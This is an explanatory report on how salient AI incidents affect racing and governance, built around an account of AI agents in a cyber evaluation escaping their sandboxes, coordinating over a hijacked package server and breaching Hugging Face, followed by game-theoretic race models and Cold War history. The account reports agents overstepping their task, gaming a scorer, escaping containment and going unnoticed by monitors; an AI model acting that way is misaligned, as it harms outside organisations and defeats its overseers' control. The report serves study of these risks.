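# How a highly visible AI incident affects racing, responsibility and governance

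## What counts as a salient AI incident, and what happened in July 2026

A salient AI incident is a failure or near miss of an AI system that the public and policymakers notice and attribute to AI. Many people who work on AI safety expect such an incident to make developers slow down, governments write rules, and whoever was at fault answer for it. Past accidents with other technologies partly support this expectation. But a frightening incident also shows what the technology can do, which may lead a company or country to speed up its own development. Others may conclude that the best protection against dangerous AI is more capable AI in the right hands. And if a failure had many small causes, each party involved can blame the others.

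The clearest test of these expectations so far began in July 2026. AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands on a computer) escaped from a test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download.

### Incidents, near misses and warning shots

An AI incident is an event in which the failure or misuse of an AI system causes harm. For example, *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay on AI policy, reports that an attacker used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude between December 2025 and February 2026 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but did not. The same essay describes one at a large Mexican water utility, where intruders were using Claude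 inside the utility's network. Without being told to, Claude identified the systems that run the physical equipment and worked out a way to reach them. The attempt failed, but it could have caused physical damage if it had succeeded.

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible to people who had doubted it. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a survey of past technology scares by AI Impacts, includes a stricter definition under which only a global catastrophe qualifies. It uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, however little harm it did. In 2026, people mostly used "warning shot" in the weaker sense. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island fits that sense well. A nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and although the harm was too small to measure, no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades.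 The accident was not the only cause, since utilities had already cancelled many planned plants and safety rules were already getting stricter.

Political scientists use a related term, "focusing event", for a sudden, harmful, widely noticed event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef and spilled 10 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska, and the next year's Oil Pollution Act began to phase in double hulls for tankers. The spill was already a serious enough problem that nobody had to believe a worse disaster was coming. A warning shot works by changing what people believe about the future. An event can be both, but a warning shot that only specialists notice is not a focusing event.

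Racing means developing or releasing AI faster, or with less care, than one would without a rival. For example, a developer is racing if it cuts a month of safety tests to a week because a competitor is about to release a model. Some events set off racing, such as the "Sputnik moment" listed by AI Impacts, in which a country discovers that a competitor has a technical ability it lacks and changes course to catch up. The same event could be a warning shot to some observers and a Sputnik moment to others.

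### What makes an event salient

People notice an event when it happens at a definite moment, is visible without special knowledge, and can be attributed to a cause. Gradual change has no definite moment. Researchers have published charts of rising AI capability for years, but *What Makes a Warning Shot?* calls it a trap to hope that such charts will move decision-makers who know little about computers. Other events are sudden but hard for the public to see. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a sandbox, an isolated computer environment for tests, and had posted on public web pages without being told to. The account was deep in a 244-page document, and few people outside the field noticed it.

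Attribution matters as much, and it need not be correct. AI Impacts compares the COVID-19 pandemic with mad cow disease. The pandemic killed millions of people, and some suspect that the virus came from a laboratory. Because nobody could settle the question, there were some efforts to ban the riskiest virus research but no significant policy change. Mad cow disease spread because farmers fed cattle meat-and-bone meal, and it had nothing to do with genetic engineering. Yet AI Impacts counts the disease among the events that turned Europe against genetically modified food in the late 1990s, when opposition rose by double digits in many countries.

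Salience is therefore a poor guide to severity, which is the amount of harm done or narrowly avoided. Hardly anyone outside the security industry discussed the thefts from the Mexican agencies, which included tax records and the records of domestic violence victims. At Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets connected with cyber tests, according to the company's own timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Yet Congress and fifteen state attorneys general sent letters about that breach within two weeks of OpenAI's admission.

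*What Makes a Warning Shot?* offers two explanations for why the Hugging Face breach drew more attention than the Mexican thefts. The breach made a good story, close to science fiction, and the companies involved told the public that it mattered, whereas details of the thefts came from lesser-known security firms. The second explanation has some merit, but it is hard to separate from the nature of the event. In Mexico a human criminal used AI as a tool, a familiar kind of story, while no human directed the attack on Hugging Face. Autonomy alone was not enough to draw wide coverage, though. On 1 July 2026 a security firm described what it believed to be the first extortion attack run from end to end by an AI agent, and only a few specialist outlets covered it. The paper also notes that OpenAI's models had found and used previously unknown software flaws, so part of the attention may reflect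 how serious the feat was.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Early press accounts of the breach conflict with what investigators found later, and the best evidence is a pair of reports from 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical reconstruction of the events. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives an outside view of how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises and were not paid, but they received about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, and their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation.

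The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent receives a target program and must use a specified weakness in it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its public products. It meant to keep the agents in sandboxes, cut off from the internet and from one another. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public.

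Many of the tasks had no solution. Before the breach, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's blog post accompanying the technical report. An agent that cannot succeed and does not give up will look for another way to get a passing score, and Wijk and colleagues think most of what followed began with this.

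Earlier signs dated back to May, when agents in training runs began leaving one another notes on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May some had used that server to reach the internet, and an internal team at OpenAI noticed at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run need not stop. The agents' traffic brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI then found that someone or something had gained administrator rights over the server. The company rebuilt it and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for that response did not realise that the agents had been communicating or understand why it mattered.

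On 8 July agents found new flaws in the package server, which, unlike the sandboxes, was connected to the internet. They used it to get online and again turned it into a message board. The main board began that evening, when an agent with an impossible task asked whether others had ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents divided up the work, and a few became coordinators, one of which sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

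The agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold useful data about the test. On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent used a flaw in Hugging Face's systems to read data from its servers, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. About 700 took part in all, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been active on the board for some hours. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for many of the company's internal services, so the intrusion went much deeper than the five customer datasets suggest.

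At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including every leading coordinator. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but guess that some outside process ended the agents' runs. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

Many agents noted in their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, that attacking another company was outside their task. Most of these carried on anyway. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. OpenAI later tested how much its missing safeguards had mattered. It found that the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI made this measurement itself, after the event, but it is a reason not to assume that the public product would behave as the agents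 did in the breach.

Accounts differ most on the agents' motive. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions, and Fortune (2026) reported the same a week later. Wijk and colleagues concluded from some 1,300 transcripts that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answer keys was secondary. Within hours of the board's start, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them if they had cheated. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

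OpenAI's August account matches METR's on the imagined scorer, though it still lists the search for solutions online as a primary driver. METR's version is based on a closer reading of the agents' reasoning and deserves more weight than anything written in July. One weakness is that most of the reading was done by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, because the transcripts were far too long for three people. The investigators warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the attackers.

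Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent had run from end to end. The company wrote that it did not know which model was behind it. It had informed law enforcement and had used AI itself to reconstruct the attack, turning to a Chinese model after the safety filters of commercial models blocked the work. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

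By then agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, and activity there set off an alarm on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the event on 21 July. It already used monitoring on other work but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI has since estimated that this monitoring, in its current form, would have caught the agents more than a day before they got into Hugging Face.

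For five days, the public knew about the AI attack but not who was responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, treated it as a glimpse of a future in which defenders use AI against the AI of criminals and hostile states. A day later, the attack turned out to have come from a leading American laboratory during a safety test.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and report three incidents in which its models had left their test environments and broken into outside organisations. The public evidence suggests these were less serious than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's models had not needed to discover a new flaw. Meta disclosed its own case on 6 August.

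### One breach, several lessons

The breach can be read as a warning, and so as a reason to slow down. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and wrote of pacing the growth of capabilities where safeguards lag behind. By then it had paused some of its training. One of the three outside investigators went further in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, saying this might be the last such warning anyone gets.

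A reader who thinks first of China can take the opposite lesson from the same facts. Schneier, a writer on computer security, argued that the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Anyone frightened by that scenario has a motive to keep American models ahead. The Trump administration was reportedly already considering a ban on leading Chinese models before OpenAI's role became public.

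Hugging Face drew a third conclusion, that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, the chipmaker Nvidia had formed an alliance of companies to build open AI tools for defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not join the alliance and asked for government tests of every sufficiently capable model before release.

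People also disagreed about whom to blame. The fifteen attorneys general, all Republicans, accused OpenAI of having "unleashed" an experimental system without reasonable controls, and Schneier asked why nobody was charging the company under the federal law against computer intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasized the signals the company had missed. OpenAI accepted that it had missed them but held that the lessons "extend to the entire AI industry". The company has an obvious interest in that view, but the cases at Anthropic and Meta give it some support.

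None of these lessons follows from the breach alone. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced a bill to let the government order the shutdown of powerful models, and cited the breach as an example of why the country needed it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter account, reports that the draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The sponsors had chosen their remedy before the breach was public, as had many of the people who argued for open models or for a faster race with China. Some of these remedies conflict. For example, a developer that holds back its strongest model for further tests also withholds it from the defenders who, in Hugging Face's view, most need it. The breach cannot settle which remedy will prevail, or whether the companies and governments with the power to act have any reason to choose the careful one.

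## Why evidence of danger can speed up a race: the models

A company that learns its new product may be dangerous usually has a reason to wait. It can run more tests and lose only some early sales. It has less reason to wait if a rival is building the same product and a failure by either company would hurt everyone. Waiting then gives up the advantage of being first without removing the danger, because the rival may release a dangerous version anyway.

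Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this problem. A few numbers represent factors such as the size of the prize and the chance of a disaster, and each player chooses whatever leaves it best off. Most of the models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, or superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond that. In the models, an incident changes what the players believe about the numbers. A more frightening incident has no effect on the race or speeds it up in some models and can stop it in others, depending mostly on what each player assumes about its rival.

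### The decision to deploy first

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleakest result. The current version dates from May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. Tan models two players, which could be countries or companies. The one that deploys AGI first is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of AGI, which changes as the technology develops. I is the cost of deploying it, π is the probability that it is safe, and D is the harm each player suffers if it is not. S is the follower's share of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

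The leader's expected payoff is:

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

The follower's expected payoff is:

SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower avoids the cost I and gets little of the prize. But it bears the same expected harm, (1 − π)D, because Tan assumes that a catastrophe would affect the whole world.

A player would rather lead than follow once the leader's payoff is the larger of the two. If we set them equal, (1 − π)D appears on both sides and drops out. What remains is the preemption threshold, the value of V at which it becomes worth deploying first:

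V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A player who is sure that the rival will deploy faces the same catastrophe whether it comes first or second, so the size of the catastrophe is no reason to prefer second place.

The survival threshold answers a different question, which is whether deploying is better than nobody deploying at all. For that the leader's payoff must be above zero, and D stays in the formula:

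V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose that the follower gets nothing (S = 0), deployment costs 10, and AGI is safe with probability 0.8. If D is 100, the preemption threshold is 12.5 and the survival threshold is 37.5. If V is 20, the leader expects 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower expects −20. Deploying brings an expected loss, but a smaller one than letting the rival deploy. Now suppose an incident convinces both players that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, so D is 200. The leader then expects −34 and the follower −40, so leading is still better by 6. The survival threshold rises to 62.5, while the preemption threshold stays at 12.5.

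Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by it. In the example, doubling D widens the region from 12.5–37.5 to 12.5–62.5. More of the deployments that would have happened anyway now carry an expected loss, but in the basic model nobody deploys sooner because D has risen. This is a weaker claim than saying that danger speeds up the race.

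Two of Tan's printed results contain algebraic slips, though correcting them doesn't change the conclusion. The suicide region exists when the preemption threshold is below the survival threshold. For S below one half, this means D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). Tan's printed condition contains V, although neither threshold depends on the current value of V. Under the correct condition, any shared danger creates the region when S is zero. Tan also defines the region's width as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold and reports that it grows with D. The width should be the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, which grows by (1 − π)/((1 − S)π) for each unit of D, or 0.25 in the example.

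In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds its fire survives as long as its enemy also holds fire, so waiting is worth roughly zero, instead of −(1 − π)D as in the AI race. The damage from war therefore doesn't cancel out when the country compares striking with waiting, and fear of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

Tan sees support for the model in 2024 and 2025, when the United States and China sped up their AI work while researchers warned of catastrophe. This is weak evidence, because the same thing would have happened if the people in charge had not believed the warnings.

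### Whose incident it is

So far both players have been equally safe. Tan then considers a player who thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Such a player has an extra reason to go first, since it believes it would lower the risk of catastrophe for everyone. Tan calls this extra reason the saviour premium. It equals D(π_self − π_rival), and with S = 0 the preemption threshold becomes:

V = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

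Tan gives Amodei and the entrepreneur Elon Musk as examples. Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Companies have commercial reasons to say such things, so the statements do not show how much the belief drives their decisions. But the belief is natural for people who have chosen to work at a particular developer, and two rivals can easily hold it about each other, although at most one of them can be right.

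D no longer cancels out in this version. If a player estimates its own safety at 0.80 and its rival's at 0.75, the threshold falls from 6.25 when D is 100 to zero when D is 200. Tan therefore expects a warning shot to accelerate a race between players who each think they are safer than the other.

But an incident happens to a particular developer, and it may change π for that developer more than it changes D for everyone. Tan does not work out this case. The table shows what the same formula gives for it, with I still at 10 and S at zero.

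| What the player believes | Own π | Rival's π | Threshold if D = 100 | Threshold if D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are equally safe | 0.80 | 0.80 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| It is the safer one | 0.80 | 0.75 | 6.25 | 0 |
| The same, after an incident at the rival | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | below 0 |
| The same, after an incident of its own | 0.70 | 0.75 | 21.4 | 28.6 |

An incident at the rival lowers the threshold to zero, so the player would deploy an AGI of no value to itself just to stop the rival from deploying first. An incident of the player's own raises the threshold to 21.4. A larger D then also begins to deter the player, who now thinks it is less safe than its rival and so expects going first to make catastrophe more likely. The cancellation is exact only if the players are equally safe.

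An incident does not always speed up the race, because the hastier of the two players does not always set the pace. Suppose one developer has an incident and will not deploy until V reaches 21.4. If its rival knows and believes this, the rival has nothing to preempt before then and can use the time for safety work. Otherwise, the rival is under as much pressure to go first as before. So a developer that becomes more cautious after its own failure slows the race much more if others can see that it has.

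A rival's incident can also make a developer doubt itself, as when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find break-ins by its own models. In the formula, π_self would then fall along with π_rival. If both fall to 0.70, the saviour premium disappears and the threshold rises to 14.3.

The threshold of zero also reflects the fact that the players can only deploy or let the rival deploy. A real developer that distrusts its rival can ask for government rules that bind both, as Amodei did after the breach.

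### Would the rival deploy anyway?

The cancellation effect depends on more than the size of D, and a real incident is unlikely to change D alone. It may also persuade everyone that AI is harder to make safe than they had thought. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.7 for both players, the preemption threshold rises from 12.5 to 14.3, so players wait slightly longer, but only because they are less likely to collect the prize. The survival threshold rises much more, from 37.5 to 57.1, so the suicide region widens.

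An incident may also raise V. The Hugging Face breach was alarming, but it also demonstrated abilities that some governments and companies would like to have. If the players put V at 12 before an incident and 13 after it, V crosses the threshold of 12.5 and the race speeds up, even if no player sees itself as a saviour.

The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy if the player does not. If the rival would also wait, the player is choosing between deploying and keeping the world as it is, and a sensible player waits until V reaches the survival threshold. In that case, more danger leads to more restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If this is right, an American government that deploys early to preempt China is reacting to a threat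 that may not exist, and may create that threat by deploying. The argument is about states and does not settle how rival companies behave.

Even a rival who is sure to deploy may not do so immediately. In Tan's model π rises with the time spent on safety research, but the comparison between leading and following uses the same π for both, as if the rival would deploy as soon as the player held back. Suppose instead that the rival needs another year and that π will have risen from 0.8 to 0.9 by then. With V at 20 and D at 100, a player who waits expects −10 and a player who deploys today expects −14, so waiting is better. The threshold V for deploying today becomes 25, and it rises to 37.5 if D doubles. Tan does not give these figures either, but they follow from his payoffs. The size of the danger therefore affects the choice again when waiting makes the eventual deployment safer.

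Tan accepts part of this point. If inspectors could confirm that a rival was far from deployment, the leader could ignore the race for a while and put safety first. But he expects the same kind of information to have the opposite effect near the end, when a lagging player that sees its rival about to deploy might rush to deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

### When more danger brings restraint

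Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) start one step earlier, before either side has committed itself. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes two countries that choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first country to get AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates gets there first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

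Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. If both countries stay at the baseline, each has an even chance of winning and expects 60. A country that accelerates alone wins with probability 0.7 and expects 76 − c. Its gain before subtracting c is 16, which is (0.5 − x)(A − B), so it does better by accelerating only if c is less than 16.

If c is 10, accelerating alone brings 66, more than the 60 from joint restraint. Both countries therefore accelerate, and each ends up with 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. If an incident convinces both countries that c is 30, accelerating alone brings only 46, so a country that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to accelerate. The situation is then a coordination game, in which joint restraint and joint acceleration are both stable, but restraint is better for both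 countries.

This result is compatible with Tan's. If the rival accelerates anyway, a country that stays at the baseline expects 44 − c and a country that joins in expects 60 − c. The difference is 16 whether c is 10 or 30, so the danger cancels in this model too. Tan writes that his model applies once the race is under way, when the rival's acceleration is no longer in question. In both models, a country whose rival races does better by racing too. The models differ in whether the countries can still choose not to race, which no formula can settle.

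In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race to superintelligence. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but races if it doubts that the other will hold back. They argue that the usual reason to race undermines itself, because if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology.

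In a game of this kind, an incident has to frighten both sides and also lead each to believe that the other is frightened and will act on it. Abraham and colleagues stress that both countries need the same assessment of the risk and some way to check what the other is doing. A public incident could help them reach the same assessment because everyone sees it at once, whereas a secret near miss inside one laboratory could not. But a public incident does not by itself give either country a way to check on the other.

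Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI products in the meantime. In the example with c at 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, restraint is stable if it earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. With a 50 per cent chance, it must earn at least 6 more. Restraint is therefore harder to keep up as AGI gets closer. But an incident that drives customers away from a careless developer would make acceleration less profitable before AGI arrives. The RAND report says its model leaves out a similar possibility, in which haste causes minor accidents and a public backlash then stalls development and shrinks the advantage of being first.

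*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be before self-interest favoured a pause. In its model, a safe victory in the race to superintelligence is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and both sides lose C if there is a catastrophe. A country can race or pause. Racing makes it faster but gives it a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while pausing means taking every precaution. The parameter σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

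The next table applies their formulas to two equally capable countries.

| Case | C above which a joint pause is stable | C above which pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), higher uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

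In the first case, an incident that raised both countries' estimate of C from 1 to 2 would turn a guaranteed race into a coordination game. For each country to pause whatever its rival did, the estimate would have to rise to almost 9. These numbers are not large if a catastrophe could mean human extinction, but a government that thinks of AI accidents as expensive yet recoverable would not estimate C that high.

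Unlike D in Tan's model, C does not cancel when the rival races, because a country that pauses still has some chance of winning. In the first case that chance is about 18 per cent, and since a careful winner causes no catastrophe, pausing cuts the overall risk from 15 to about 12 per cent. This is odd in a model of a moratorium, because a country with an 18 per cent chance of building superintelligence first has not really stopped building it. If pausing cut that chance to zero, the country would have no influence on the danger and C would cancel. The results for a joint pause are easier to accept, because both countries remove the danger.

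The result changes when one country has a lead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leading country would win 88 per cent of the time if both acted alike. The leader is better off pausing once C passes about 1.4, even if its rival races. The country behind keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. If an incident leaves both countries with an estimate of C between those two values, the leader pauses and the country behind tries to overtake it.

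Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C are rising. Their evidence, mostly open letters, opinion polls and international summits from 2023 and 2024, shows growing concern but not that any government has come near the thresholds. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence. However, Root (2026) points in a similar direction in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finding that risks that accumulate and affect everyone could create conditions for cooperation.

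In the models so far, a country mostly chooses between going fast and going slowly. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), instead lets countries choose how powerful a version of a technology to deploy. Choosing a more powerful version improves a country's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the winner and the loser alike. Countries learn as time passes, so a version that is risky today will be safer later. A country loses e if its rival wins the race, and each side loses 1 in a disaster. The paper calls e enmity. Since e is always below 1, every country would rather lose the race than share a disaster.

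More danger can restrain both sides in this model. In one example with low enmity, both countries deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the country that is behind waits. Above 20 per cent, the leader waits too. Waiting can help here because the rival may also wait and because knowledge keeps improving. Tan's comparison leaves out both conditions. Where there are several stable outcomes, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, so these figures describe roughly the best case.

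By the same logic, a repair that makes a powerful version somewhat safer can raise the overall risk of disaster, because a country that had held it back may now deploy it. An incident that leads to a narrow technical fix could therefore leave the world less safe than one that only frightens people. Stafford and colleagues find that the risk rises only up to a point, and that a large enough improvement in safety reduces it.

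In this model, more enmity between countries never makes the race safer. If enmity is moderate, a country that has fallen behind tends to wait. If enmity is high and that country is fairly capable, it cuts corners to try to catch up, and the leader may respond by taking more risk. Some incidents change how countries see each other. An attack by a Chinese AI model on an American company, for example, would make AI look more dangerous and China look more hostile. In the model, the perceived danger favours restraint, but the perceived hostility works against it.

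### A race in the laboratory

These models assume players who calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people behave in a simplified race. Its main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. In every round, each participant chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A participant who won or tied could suffer a setback, with a probability that rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

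The researchers had preregistered their main hypothesis that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was higher. They found no difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. A measure of each person's appetite for risk did not predict Unsafe choices either. People chose Unsafe often in all three groups.

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched 2,888 decisions from the second round onward for what did predict behaviour. The clearest pattern was imitation. If their opponent had just chosen Unsafe, participants' estimated odds of choosing it too were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, with the other variables at their reference values. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

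The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. When both players had last chosen Safe, participants who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being ahead was either close to zero or slightly more Unsafe choices. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, so they are best treated as ideas to test in another experiment.

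The experiment does not test the cancellation effect, because the risk fell only on the person who took it. It also doesn't show how players react to an accident, because none happened during the race. It is still relevant because a private risk ought to deter people more than a shared one, yet raising it from 60 to 90 per cent made no visible difference. If governments and companies are at all like these participants, news that a rival is cutting corners could affect them more than news that cutting corners is dangerous, and an incident often brings both.

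### Changing the payoffs

Tan still expects warning shots to work if they lead governments to change what the players stand to win or lose, and he proposes two ways to do this.

One is private liability, a penalty that does not cancel out because only the leader pays it. With S at zero and a liability of D_private, the preemption threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)D_private)/π. In the running example, with D at 100, a liability of 100 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5, where the leader would break even if it counted its own share of the catastrophe. A liability of 200 raises it to 62.5, where deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players together, since a catastrophe harms both. Tan therefore sets the ideal liability at 2D.

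No company or country could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and no court might survive to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that developers post money before they deploy, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. He regards the method as best suited to severe but survivable failures, and any amount would raise the threshold somewhat. His formula does not quite match his description. In the formula, the developer pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, but under the escrow rule it pays for any uncertified deployment, even if the AI is safe, which is a much stronger deterrent. In the example, a deposit of 40 under the escrow rule would deter as much as a liability of 200.

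Liability also does not change the prize. A player who expects total dominance from winning may accept losing the deposit, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a larger private penalty always changes behaviour. Tan does not address how to divide liability among several parties who contributed to a failure, since only the leader deploys anything in his model.

Prize-sharing works on the other side of the payoffs. If the follower receives a guaranteed share of the benefits, second place is less frightening and there is less reason to rush. The preemption threshold rises as S grows, and at S = 0.5 no prize is large enough to make anyone go first just to beat the rival. Tan calculates the share that brings the threshold up to the level that is best for both players together:

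S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example this share is 40 per cent, which also closes the suicide region. The winner would share through a "windfall clause", an agreement made in advance to hand over part of the gains from AGI. If an incident doubles D from 100 to 200, the required share rises to about 44 per cent, so a more frightening incident requires a more generous agreement. The agreement would be hard to enforce because, if Tan is right about what AGI would do, nobody else would be strong enough to make the winner keep its promise.

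## What earlier scares did to competition

In the models, a rival's progress and the technology's danger are separate quantities, and a real scare can change either. Sputnik showed Americans in 1957 that the Soviet Union had put a satellite in orbit before they had. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 showed both superpowers how close their weapons had brought them to disaster. Among companies, a recall or a plane crash may reveal that a competitor is weak, that a product is dangerous, or both. Recalls and crashes are common enough for researchers to measure what happened to rival companies.

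### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It weighed 84 kilograms and did little except send out radio beeps. But the rocket that launched it was a version of a new intercontinental ballistic missile, built to carry a nuclear warhead as far as the United States. The Soviet Union had announced a successful test of the missile in August, and most Americans had taken little notice.

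American planners feared that a surprise attack with such missiles could destroy their bombers on the ground. In a Special National Intelligence Estimate of December 1957, since declassified, American intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use by mid-1959. They thought the Soviet Union could have about 100 one year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first. The columnist Joseph Alsop went further in 1958, warning of 1,000 Soviet ICBMs in 1961 against 70 American ones. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

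The evidence for the gap was thin. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts relied mostly on estimates of how many missiles Soviet factories could build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged high estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, tended to give higher estimates than the Army and Navy.

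In February 1960 the intelligence agencies still projected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961. Satellites began to return photographs in August 1960, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the true number at about six or fewer. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better one.

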